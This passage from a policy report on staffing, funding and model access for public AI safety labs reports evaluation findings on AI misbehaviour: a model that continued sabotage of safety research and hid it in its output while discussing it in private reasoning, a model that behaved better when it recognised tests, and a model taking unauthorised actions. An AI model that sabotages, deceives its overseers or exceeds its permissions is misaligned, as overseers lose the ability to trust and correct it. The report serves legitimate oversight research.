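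Hiring professors away from universities would harm teaching. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities these professors left later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The study didn't measure safety research, but the students probably learned less about the newest methods, and that would affect future safety researchers too. A lab could limit the damage by letting professors keep a part-time university post, or by hiring new PhDs instead of their supervisors.

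### How long people stay

A lab's size depends as much on how long people stay as on how many it hires. If the number of staff is steady, then:

Staff = hires per year × average stay in years

This is because a lab of constant size loses as many people each year as it hires. If the average stay is 2.5 years, a lab of 100 loses 40 people a year and needs 40 recruits to replace them. If people stayed for five years, the same 40 recruits a year would sustain a staff of 200. Useful work would more than double, because each recruit would spend a smaller share of their time learning the job. The last column below assumes that learning the job takes six months.

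| Hires per year | Average stay | Staff | Staff past their first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 years | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 2.5 years | 100 | 80 |
| 40 | 5 years | 200 | 180 |

A growing lab has to hire more people than the formula gives. AISI's technical team tripled to about 100 in two years, growing by about 35 people a year. If its staff stayed 2.5 years on average, about 26 a year would also have left, so it would have needed about 61 recruits a year. A network of 400 researchers with the same average stay would need 160 recruits a year just to keep its size, about a quarter of the 620 technical safety researchers worldwide in the strict 2025 estimate. No network could take that many from the existing field for long, so it would have to train newcomers or keep people longer.

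AISI has not published how long its staff stay on average, and the 12-month commitment it asked of its research director is a minimum. Its leadership has changed quickly. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks* listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's new post. By November, the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, described Irving as a former chief scientist, and the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung's new post keeps her experience in the institute, and an interim director is supposed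 to be temporary, so these changes are weaker evidence of a problem than CAISI's loss of two directors within three months.

The same careers page listed no open technical posts a month after the Treasury had promised the institute more money. So a lack of applicants was probably not what limited the institute's size then.

Short stays are a bigger problem when staff need security vetting. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but its usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level requires ten or more. Not every post needs vetting, but a researcher who moves to London, qualifies for clearance after two years and leaves after two and a half can do sensitive work for at most six months.

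Companies also lose people. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026 after less than a year, one of several prominent departures within weeks, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Still, leading companies seem to keep most recruits for longer than a tour of duty. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of recruits were still at Anthropic after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If people kept leaving at those rates, the average stay would be about nine years at Anthropic and five at OpenAI. A lab with an average stay of 2.5 years would keep only about 45% of its recruits for two years. These companies are young, though, and may not keep retaining people this well, especially once employees can sell their shares.

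### Staff at the nuclear laboratories

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have kept scientists for decades without matching the highest private pay. In 1999 a commission created by Congress and led by Henry Chiles, a retired admiral, warned that the weapons workforce was ageing and that the laboratories had to train successors before the experienced designers retired. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on hiring at all eight weapons sites. It found that the contractors' strategies to recruit and retain critically skilled workers "are generally effective".

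The auditors credited measures including competitive pay for the area, good benefits and the chance to work with advanced equipment. The remaining difficulties had less to do with salary than with slow security clearances, the small number of US citizens among technically trained graduates, and sites that were remote or expensive to live in. Security rules could also drive people away. A commission under John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, warned in 2002 that the rules the Department of Energy had tightened after a spying scandal were damaging morale and science.

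Job security also mattered at Los Alamos, where staff had long belonged to a University of California pension scheme that rewards long service. When a new contractor took over in 2006, it gave recruits a less generous plan, and many senior staff retired around then. A public AI lab could also use a pension to retain staff. AISI's contribution rate is high, but it applies to about half of a top researcher's salary, and a pension does little to keep a 25-year-old who plans to stay for two years.

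The nuclear laboratories could keep staff more easily than a public AI lab could, because a bomb designer who leaves Los Alamos can't do the same work for a private company. A researcher who tests AI models can do nearly the same work at OpenAI for several times the pay. The laboratories' computer specialists are a better comparison. Silicon Valley was eager to hire them during the boom around 2000, and the laboratories found them much harder to keep. Facilities and a sense of mission can keep people despite a moderate pay gap, but the nuclear record has no example of a whole profession staying at a sixth of its market pay.

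### Ways to hire and keep people

An FFRDC can set salaries outside the federal pay scale. The Federation of American Scientists considers this one of the main reasons to create one, since CAISI would remain bound by federal hiring rules even if it grew. But an FFRDC can pay more only if its budget is large enough. The Federation uses the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC, for comparison. The institute's total budget, including buildings and computers, is about $186,000 per employee, so its average pay must be below the federal pay cap.

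Fixed tours of duty could attract company researchers who would refuse to give up $1 million a year indefinitely but might do it for 18 months, particularly if their old employer promised to take them back. But in the table, a lab that hires 40 such recruits a year has 60 staff, and a third of them are still learning the job. Tours suit a project with a clear end, such as a new test for one kind of cyberattack, better than a method that takes five years to develop. The lab also needs permanent staff who remember what earlier teams tried. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already struggles to pass on knowledge when people leave, according to a 2023 audit cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*.

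A secondment, in which the company keeps paying an employee it lends, removes the pay gap but limits the work that employee can do at a testing lab. A secondee from Anthropic should not judge Anthropic's models, because of bias, and should not see the secrets of an unreleased OpenAI model either. If the lab mostly tests models from a few competing companies, the secondee can do hardly any of its testing. They could still build shared tools or work on alignment methods for open models. American agencies can borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but it does not cover for-profit companies.

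Fellowships paid for by a foundation could raise pay without changing the civil service scale. The Federation wants Congress to create a foundation for NIST that could take private donations and run a technical fellowship that could compete for AI researchers. Its model is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion since 1995. That foundation also accepted money from Coca-Cola for work on diet and obesity, and the National Football League allegedly tried to influence which researchers would receive money it had given through a similar body to study brain injuries. The Federation would therefore ban anonymous donations and keep donors out of decisions about projects. AI fellowships would need such rules from the start, because much of the money would probably come from the AI industry. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, have pledged to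 give away 80% of their shares.

A network would probably do best to combine higher pay for a permanent core with short tours or fellowships for everyone else. Extending the average stay from 2.5 to five years would increase a lab's staff as much as doubling its rate of hiring, without the need to find more recruits.

### Conflicts of interest

Researchers who know frontier models best often own shares in the companies that make them. US law bars federal employees from official work that affects their own financial interests. An official who has to sell shares to comply can apply to postpone the capital gains tax, but loses any later growth. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by The New York Times' estimate in May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. Ignoring dilution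 by new shares, $100,000 of stock bought at the first valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the second. Requiring people to sell is fair, but at these growth rates it can cost a recruit far more than the pay cut does. People who join after a share offering give up less, since they can sell at a market price and much of the growth may be over.

Weaker safeguards may satisfy officials but not outsiders. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, the British research agency, joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America and planned to keep both posts. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved precautions. Clifford gave up the ARIA post within five days, under pressure from senior members of parliament (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Nobody showed that he had favoured Anthropic, but ARIA funds AI safety research and outsiders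 had no way to check the precautions.

An overly strict conflict-of-interest rule would also hurt hiring. Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI after four days, reportedly because of past work for Anthropic. If a former employer is enough to disqualify someone, a public lab can't hire most of the people who know how companies train their models. A workable alternative is for the lab to require staff to sell their shares, keep them off tests of a recent employer's models for a year or two, and publish both conditions.

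### When staff leave for companies

A researcher who moves from a public lab to a company brings knowledge of the lab's methods, which can increase the use of public research. Suppose 40 people leave a lab of 100 each year, and half of them join company safety teams and stay for 2.5 years. By the staffing formula, the companies would then have 50 safety researchers trained at the lab. If the companies created new posts for them, the lab would be supporting the work of 150 people on a budget for 100, and the extra 50 would count towards E, the private research that public labs make possible. If the companies would have filled the same posts anyway, the only gain would be better recruits.

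When a researcher leaves for industry, the lab has to replace someone who knew why an earlier test had failed, and the government may lose the only official able to dispute a company's account of its own model. A federated network could reduce these losses if some staff moved to other member labs rather than to industry, though differences in pay, pensions and vetting make such moves difficult. A researcher with British security clearance, for example, might have to be vetted again in Canada.

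The prospect of a company job may also affect how people work before they leave. Studies of finance give mixed evidence. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues (2016) found that credit analysts gave more favourable ratings to companies that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. AI testers have reasons to be both tough and lenient. They can impress a future employer by breaking its safeguards, since it wants to hire people who can do that, but they have less reason to write a report that would delay its most valuable product. Requiring testers to wait before joining a company whose models they have tested would reduce the temptation to go easy on it. It would also put off recruits who plan to stay at the public lab for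 only two years, and at present those are many of the people willing to come.

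## Access to frontier models and computing power

A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a public lab takes a pay cut and can usually only send questions to a leading model, for as long as the company that owns it allows. That is enough for some safety research, but other kinds can't be done without the model's internal parameters or a record of its training, however many people the lab hires.

### What each kind of research needs

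Researchers usually sort access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and often lets the tester train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives the tester access to the parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and the activations, which are the values computed as the model processes text.

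Papers label levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's written reasoning as black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, puts the raw reasoning one level higher. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) lists training data and source code separately as "outside-the-box" access, because a tester could have a model's parameters and still know little about how the company made it.

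Tests of what a model can do mostly need queries. To find out whether a model can break into a network, a team gives it a practice network and watches. Queries work less well for rare behaviour. If a model would explain a dangerous laboratory step in one of every 10,000 answers, a tester would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With grey-box access, the tester can write out the dangerous answer and read off the probability the model assigns to it, but this works only for the wording the tester thought of.

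Testing how a model could be misused requires a version with relaxed safeguards. If a filter blocks every question about pathogens, the tester learns that the filter works but not what information the model could provide to someone who gets past it. The company therefore has to switch the filter off or supply a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse. Anthropic describes running cybersecurity evaluations without the usual cyber safeguards as standard.

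Interpretability research requires access to a model's parameters and activations. In 2025, Anthropic's own researchers found signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tracked whether the model represented a situation as a test. When they weakened those signals, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. Outside researchers limited to querying the model would have seen only the better behaviour.

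To find out how a trait arises in a model, researchers need its training data and checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. They can then look for the stage at which the trait appeared and retrain the model without the data that seems to cause it. AISI and EleutherAI could study the removal of harmful material from training data because they trained their own models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters.

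| Research | Access it needs | What AISI has for leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Queries, preferably with the model's full reasoning | Yes, often before release |
| Misuse tests | Versions with relaxed safeguards, details of filters | Yes, from some companies |
| Interpretability | Parameters and activations | None that it has reported |
| Origins of a trait | Training data and checkpoints | Some checkpoints to query, no training data |

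Few other public bodies seem to have more access. Brundage and colleagues say outside access to model internals, source code and training data is "highly limited" and depends on what each developer chooses to give. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses an outside regulator as its standard example of an investigator who has only a model's inputs and outputs. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to government reviews before release, but agreeing to a review does not mean letting reviewers see the training data.

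Companies have reason to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. Someone with white-box access could steal the model, and even word probabilities can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface, or by inviting them on site. A public lab with vetted staff and secure buildings should find it easier to get such access than a small non-profit.

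### AISI's voluntary agreements

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation.

Voluntary cooperation has given government researchers considerable access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that the public could not use, internal security information and data from its safety filters. The researchers' findings led the company to change its defences.

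AISI received a snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, before the model's release. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes scenarios in which the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. The model never began to sabotage the research on its own. AISI then gave it records of work in which another model had already started a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, compared with 3% for the older Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where it continued, it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its output, compared with 5–8% for the older models.

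AISI could measure that mismatch because it could read the reasoning. It did not know what caused the mismatch and could not investigate the cause without Anthropic's training records.

AISI also ran cyber tests, giving Mythos Preview network access and up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts when AISI tested it a month later. When AISI published the April results, it did not include the terms on which Anthropic had supplied the model.

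Access terms differ between companies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of sabotage tests, AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI also wanted its test to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that the models would not recognise it as a test. It had to work out how the tool was built by intercepting the requests that its own copy sent to Anthropic, whereas an Anthropic employee could presumably have looked at the source code. AISI also had only a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues note, while under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

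### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

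The White House reversed its position after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it. When reporters asked him whether the deal would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

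Anthropic has not explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. British officials suspected that the company was falling into line with the Trump administration. But AISI had reported a few weeks earlier that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of its tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened security. Either reason would be enough to explain the decision, but a public lab cannot rule out a third, that the company withheld the next model because of an unwelcome finding. Testers who believe this may soften their reports even if no company has ever threatened them.

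### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can request access through a model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

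These powers were written for a regulator and suit researchers less well. The Commission may use them to check whether a company complies with the law or to investigate a serious risk, which doesn't cover a scientist who wants to study a model's activations for six months to try out an idea. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's legal powers over a model may begin later than AISI's voluntary access. If a company reserves a model for American organisations, the Act may not apply to it at all. In September 2026 Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5, although it had already released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners.

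A company under legal order may also hand over only what the law requires, while a willing partner sometimes offers more, such as the filter data that Anthropic gave to British and American testers. A public lab would probably do best with a friendly agreement backed by legal power. A network that included both Britain, which has the agreements, and the Commission, which has the legal power, could not simply combine these advantages, because the Act obliges the Commission to protect the trade secrets it obtains.

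### The AI Biosecurity Lab

A lab depends more on its suppliers when they also provide much of its resources. In October 2026 the British government announced an independent non-profit laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Part of its work will count as safety research, since its remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse, but its first two tasks are closer to public health.

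Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, stresses that the companies' share is not cash. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The announcement named no director, site or start date, and gave no period for the public money.

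The arrangement gives the government resources it could not easily get otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most capable biology models, so a lab without "trusted access" might be unable to use them at any price. Credits also let the lab hire more people, because it does not have to spend its public money on computing. At AISI's average cost of £660,000 per technical employee, £100 million pays for about 150 years of work, or 30 people for five years.

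But £200 million in credits is worth that much only if the lab would have spent £200 million with those suppliers anyway. Credits can't pay a virologist or equip a laboratory. They also encourage the lab to build its methods around two companies' products, and after a few years switching would be expensive. If the lab then found that one sponsor's model gave real help to someone designing a pathogen, its managers would have to publish that finding while the company's credits were due for renewal.

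The conflict is milder here than it would be at AISI, because detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines do not involve judging the sponsors. Having two rival sponsors also helps, since either could leave without closing the lab. The government could reduce the remaining risk by publishing the agreements and fixing the commitments for several years, whatever the lab finds. It should be more cautious about extending this arrangement to safety testing. The same month, Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research, nearly three times AISI's yearly budget. Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, so its interests differ from those of a company being tested, but it still gains when AI spending grows.

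### Public and private computing budgets

Four American companies planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. No public plan comes close, even allowing for the share that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

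| Plan | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending | Up to $740 billion | 2026 alone |
| "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion | Proposed, over three years |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion | Announced February 2025 |
| Two machines at Oak Ridge | $1 billion, public and private | Announced October 2025 |

Juijn, Pataki and colleagues set the budget in *CERN for AI* at the level they thought Europe would need for competitive computing. At $1.20 to the euro, that is $12–14 billion a year, so the four companies together planned to spend 50 to 60 times as much. In Juijn and colleagues' 2024 comparison, the EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 chips suited to AI. Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

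The American national laboratories are buying larger supercomputers, which the Genesis Mission will use for science. In October 2025 the Department of Energy and Nvidia announced two for Argonne, one with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and one with 100,000, which would be large for a public machine. But companies are investing in the larger one and expect to use it, and a safety team would also have to compete with physicists and chemists for time on it.

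These comparisons matter a great deal to a lab that wants to train frontier models but very little to one that tests them. For most safety research, permission to use a model is harder to get than computing power. At list prices, one 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten cost about $850, which is less than AISI spends on a technical employee in half a day. Interpretability research on large models costs more because the lab has to run the model on its own chips, but it doesn't require a company's budget.

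### Open-weight models as a substitute

A lab doesn't need permission to study an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Its researchers can read the activations, remove the safeguards and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, because no company or government can take back the downloaded copy. AISI's Model Transparency team already relies on such models for some of its work.

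Open-weight models are also closer to the frontier than they used to be, at least in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, the gap was nearly seven months. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months. A later result also suggests a smaller gap. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the July test by UK AISI and CAISI, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged in AISI's own tests.

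Whether a lag of four to seven months matters depends on the research question. A method for reading a model's intentions from its activations will probably take longer than that to develop, so a researcher loses little by starting on an open model. But researchers who want to explain why Mythos Preview hides sabotage in its output need access to Mythos Preview, because work on an open model such as GLM-5.2 can't explain it. The estimate of the lag does not cover biology or deception, which AISI did not compare. It also predates any open model that matches the jump AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

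Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data, so these models are often no help in studying how a trait originated. A lab that relies on them also still depends on outside suppliers, now mainly Chinese companies that could stop releasing weights whenever they or their government chose. The lab could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but they would soon be outdated.

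A public lab also shouldn't press for more open releases just because it finds them useful. Developers can't withdraw a dangerous open model or monitor who uses it, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the safeguards on recent open models barely hindered it. Developers may be able to add some protection during training. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training could undo it.

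As a cheaper compromise, companies could release small relatives of their closed models. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the law to require an "analog" with 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters, trained on the same data. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000. In support, they cite evidence that fixes found in small models often carry over to larger ones. In one experiment, researchers found a way to suppress a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters. When they transferred it to models three and six times the size, the behaviour fell from nearly 100% of triggered cases to under 5%.

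That is encouraging, but a frontier model can be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog under this rule, and some traits may appear only in the larger model. For example, a small model that can't plan a deception is poorly suited to studying how models hide one. Upadhyay and colleagues also work for Martian, a company that would gain from the access they propose. Still, an analog trained on a company's real data would give outsiders something they can't now get from queries or open-weight models.

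### Public labs that train their own models

Some public labs have avoided the access problem by training their own models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government backs, develops the Intern family of open models and has produced substantial safety research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. It set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk in each area. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. The work on collusion belongs to multi-agent safety, which the leading Western companies had neglected.

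The same laboratory's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that it trained to become safer and more capable at the same time. The researchers started from a 72-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the new model scored about 47% higher on safety benchmarks, on average. The risk tests mostly needed only queries. So Shanghai's best-known safety research depended less on the laboratory's ability to train large models than one might expect.

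Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the parameters, data recipe, training code and intermediate checkpoints. The team's safeguards dealt mainly with privacy, copyright, toxic text and keeping the model from reproducing its training data. The team also ran standard safety benchmarks, but little of this work is safety research in the strict sense.

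Apertus may do more for safety through other people's work. A researcher anywhere can trace a trait through its checkpoints and check which texts might have caused it, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for Mythos. In the formula, that adds to E if companies build on the results. However, Apertus's capability limits what researchers can learn from it. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than the roughly 10²⁵ that Juijn and colleagues give for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier. Researchers can use a model of that size to study how toxic language or a simple bias arises, but probably not how a model learns to hide sabotage from its user.

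### Would a public frontier model speed up the race?

To study the most dangerous traits by examining a model's internals without a company's permission, a public lab would have to train a model much larger than Apertus. It would compete with private labs for chips and engineers, and any training advances it published would help all developers. Rivals might also cut their testing short to stay ahead of it.

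A public lab with a fiftieth of the leading labs' budget is unlikely to make them speed up as long as it stays behind. OpenAI worries about Anthropic and Google, and a European model a generation behind would not change its release dates. But even a trailing lab can add to the political pressure to move faster. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched an OpenAI model from the previous year at a much lower price. DeepSeek did not take the lead, but President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and politicians in several countries used it to argue for faster development.

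The sponsor's reasons for building the model may matter more than the model's size. Juijn and colleagues make trustworthy AI the core mission of their lab, but they also present the lab as a way to put Europe "back on the map" and subtitle their plan *The EU's seat at the table*. Ministers who fund a lab to raise Europe's standing will ask each year how far it is behind OpenAI, and its director will struggle to satisfy them with a paper on interpretability. Publishing the model's parameters would make matters worse, since every developer behind the public lab could start from its model.

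The middle option, training smaller models purely for experiments, would bring much of the benefit with less of this risk if the lab kept every checkpoint and data source on record. Such models would not compete with anyone's product. The lab would still depend on companies for access to the internals of the most capable models, but a legal right to that access would add less to the race than a rival model would. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should meanwhile work more on projects that need no privileged access, such as methods to verify what AI developers are doing and ways to trace an agent's actions back to whoever deployed it.

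## How a network of labs divides and checks its work

A network of public labs can try several approaches to a problem at once, and its members can check one another's results. But labs with similar staff and sponsors tend to choose similar projects, and checking a colleague's result earns less credit than publishing a new one. Networks in nuclear weapons, farming and particle physics have worked for decades on rules to deal with these problems, with mixed success. The international network of AI institutes is two years old and has mostly compared testing methods.

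### Ten labs, one problem

Suppose ten labs are each looking for a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its intentions, and each has a 10% chance of finding one. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If all ten labs make the same bet, such as relying on the same theory of how models represent intentions, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that any of them succeeds stays at 10%. The average number of successful labs is one whether their bets are shared or independent, so a count of papers would not reveal the difference. But when the labs share a bet, that average comes from a 10% chance that all ten find the same thing, which is worth little more than one lab finding it.

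| Different approaches among the ten labs | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

The chance depends on the number of approaches, so a single lab with ten independent teams would also reach 65%. A federation's advantage is that no director can close nine of the teams after deciding that the tenth has the best idea. But each lab is small, and if dividing the money ten ways cut each lab's chance from 10% to 5%, the network's chance would fall to 40%. A central lab that put all the money into one approach would then do better only if that approach's chance exceeded 40%. That seems unlikely for a problem nobody understands yet, but quite possible for an engineering task that mainly needs people and computing.

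### What checking and agreement cost

If a test misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time, two labs that test independently will both miss it 9% of the time. But if both labs run the same software and a bug in it causes the misses, the second test won't catch what the first missed. Shared tools such as AISI's Inspect save work and make results easier to compare, but a bug in one affects every user. A network that adopts a shared tool should probably pay a member or two to keep using different software.

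Such independence means doing some work twice. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, listed avoiding duplicated research among the main benefits of cooperation between AI institutes. It also warned that collaboration takes staff time and possibly money. A sensible compromise is to have more than one lab run the tests where a mistake would do the most harm, such as tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and to divide up the rest, as the centres in the Human Genome Project divided up the chromosomes.

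Local funding has a similar trade-off. A government that pays for its own lab can make it study local problems, and Kenya has more reason than Britain to study fraud in Kiswahili. But when governments pay for something together, each tends to want a share of the contracts, whether or not its suppliers are the best. At ITER, the fusion experiment under construction in France, members contribute mostly components made at home. Six of them made superconducting cable for a single set of magnets, and Europe and South Korea split the nine sections of the reactor vessel. Dividing the work this way cost more, but it gave members experience they wanted. The project is more than a decade behind its original schedule, partly because some of the vessel sections were the wrong shape to weld together.

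### Los Alamos and Livermore

The American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, in September 1952, nine years after Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and President Truman had ordered work on a hydrogen bomb a few months later. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. His allies included Ernest Lawrence, whose Berkeley laboratory could run the new site, and the Air Force, which was prepared to pay for its own laboratory if the Atomic Energy Commission refused.

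The Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, had opposed the plan, partly because a second laboratory would compete with the first for the few people who could do the work. This would also have been displacement, with one public lab drawing staff from another.

Los Alamos answered Teller's complaint by setting off the first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, before Livermore had contributed anything. Livermore's first three test devices all fell far short of their planned yield. But its first director, Herbert York, made it a policy to pursue designs that were smaller, lighter or otherwise more extreme than anything Los Alamos had built, and Livermore eventually produced a warhead small enough for the Polaris submarine missile, which went to sea in 1960.

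The two laboratories took different approaches, and rivalry was a large part of the reason, since Livermore would have been hard to justify if it had only repeated Los Alamos's work. It is less clear how much the country gained, because Los Alamos might have designed a similar warhead with Livermore's money. The laboratories also competed to give the armed forces what they wanted, and the armed forces cared more about weight and yield than about safety devices.

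Reviewing each other's work became more important for Los Alamos and Livermore, which design US nuclear weapons, after the country stopped testing in 1992 and designers could no longer settle disagreements with underground tests. Under a law passed in 2002, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts, must report each year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable. Each director must appoint a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories to challenge the assessment. Los Alamos and Livermore also analyse some of each other's weapons with simulation programs that they developed separately. Maintaining two sets of programs is expensive, but if the laboratories shared one set, any error in it would affect both laboratories' results.

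A National Academies committee examined this system in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). It found that peer review of the nuclear components was working well but that design competition had greatly declined, because the laboratories had competed mostly on paper since nuclear testing ended. The committee wanted teams to compete to build complete prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion. A network of AI labs could easily make the opposite mistake by holding many competitions for new methods without having anyone check the winning ones.

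Rival labs know where to look for each other's errors, but they may share interests that neither will question. In 1978, while President Carter was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore met with him and argued against it. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. If all the labs in an AI network depended on funding for testing, they might correct one another's statistics for years without asking whether a whole type of test was worth running.

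A government task force also objected to the duplication. In 1995 the group, led by former Motorola head Robert Galvin, proposed moving much of Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos to save money. President Clinton kept both labs, which was easier because one government paid for both and wanted a second opinion on its weapons. A British minister may be less willing to pay for a second opinion on a French lab's test.

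### CGIAR's crops and donors

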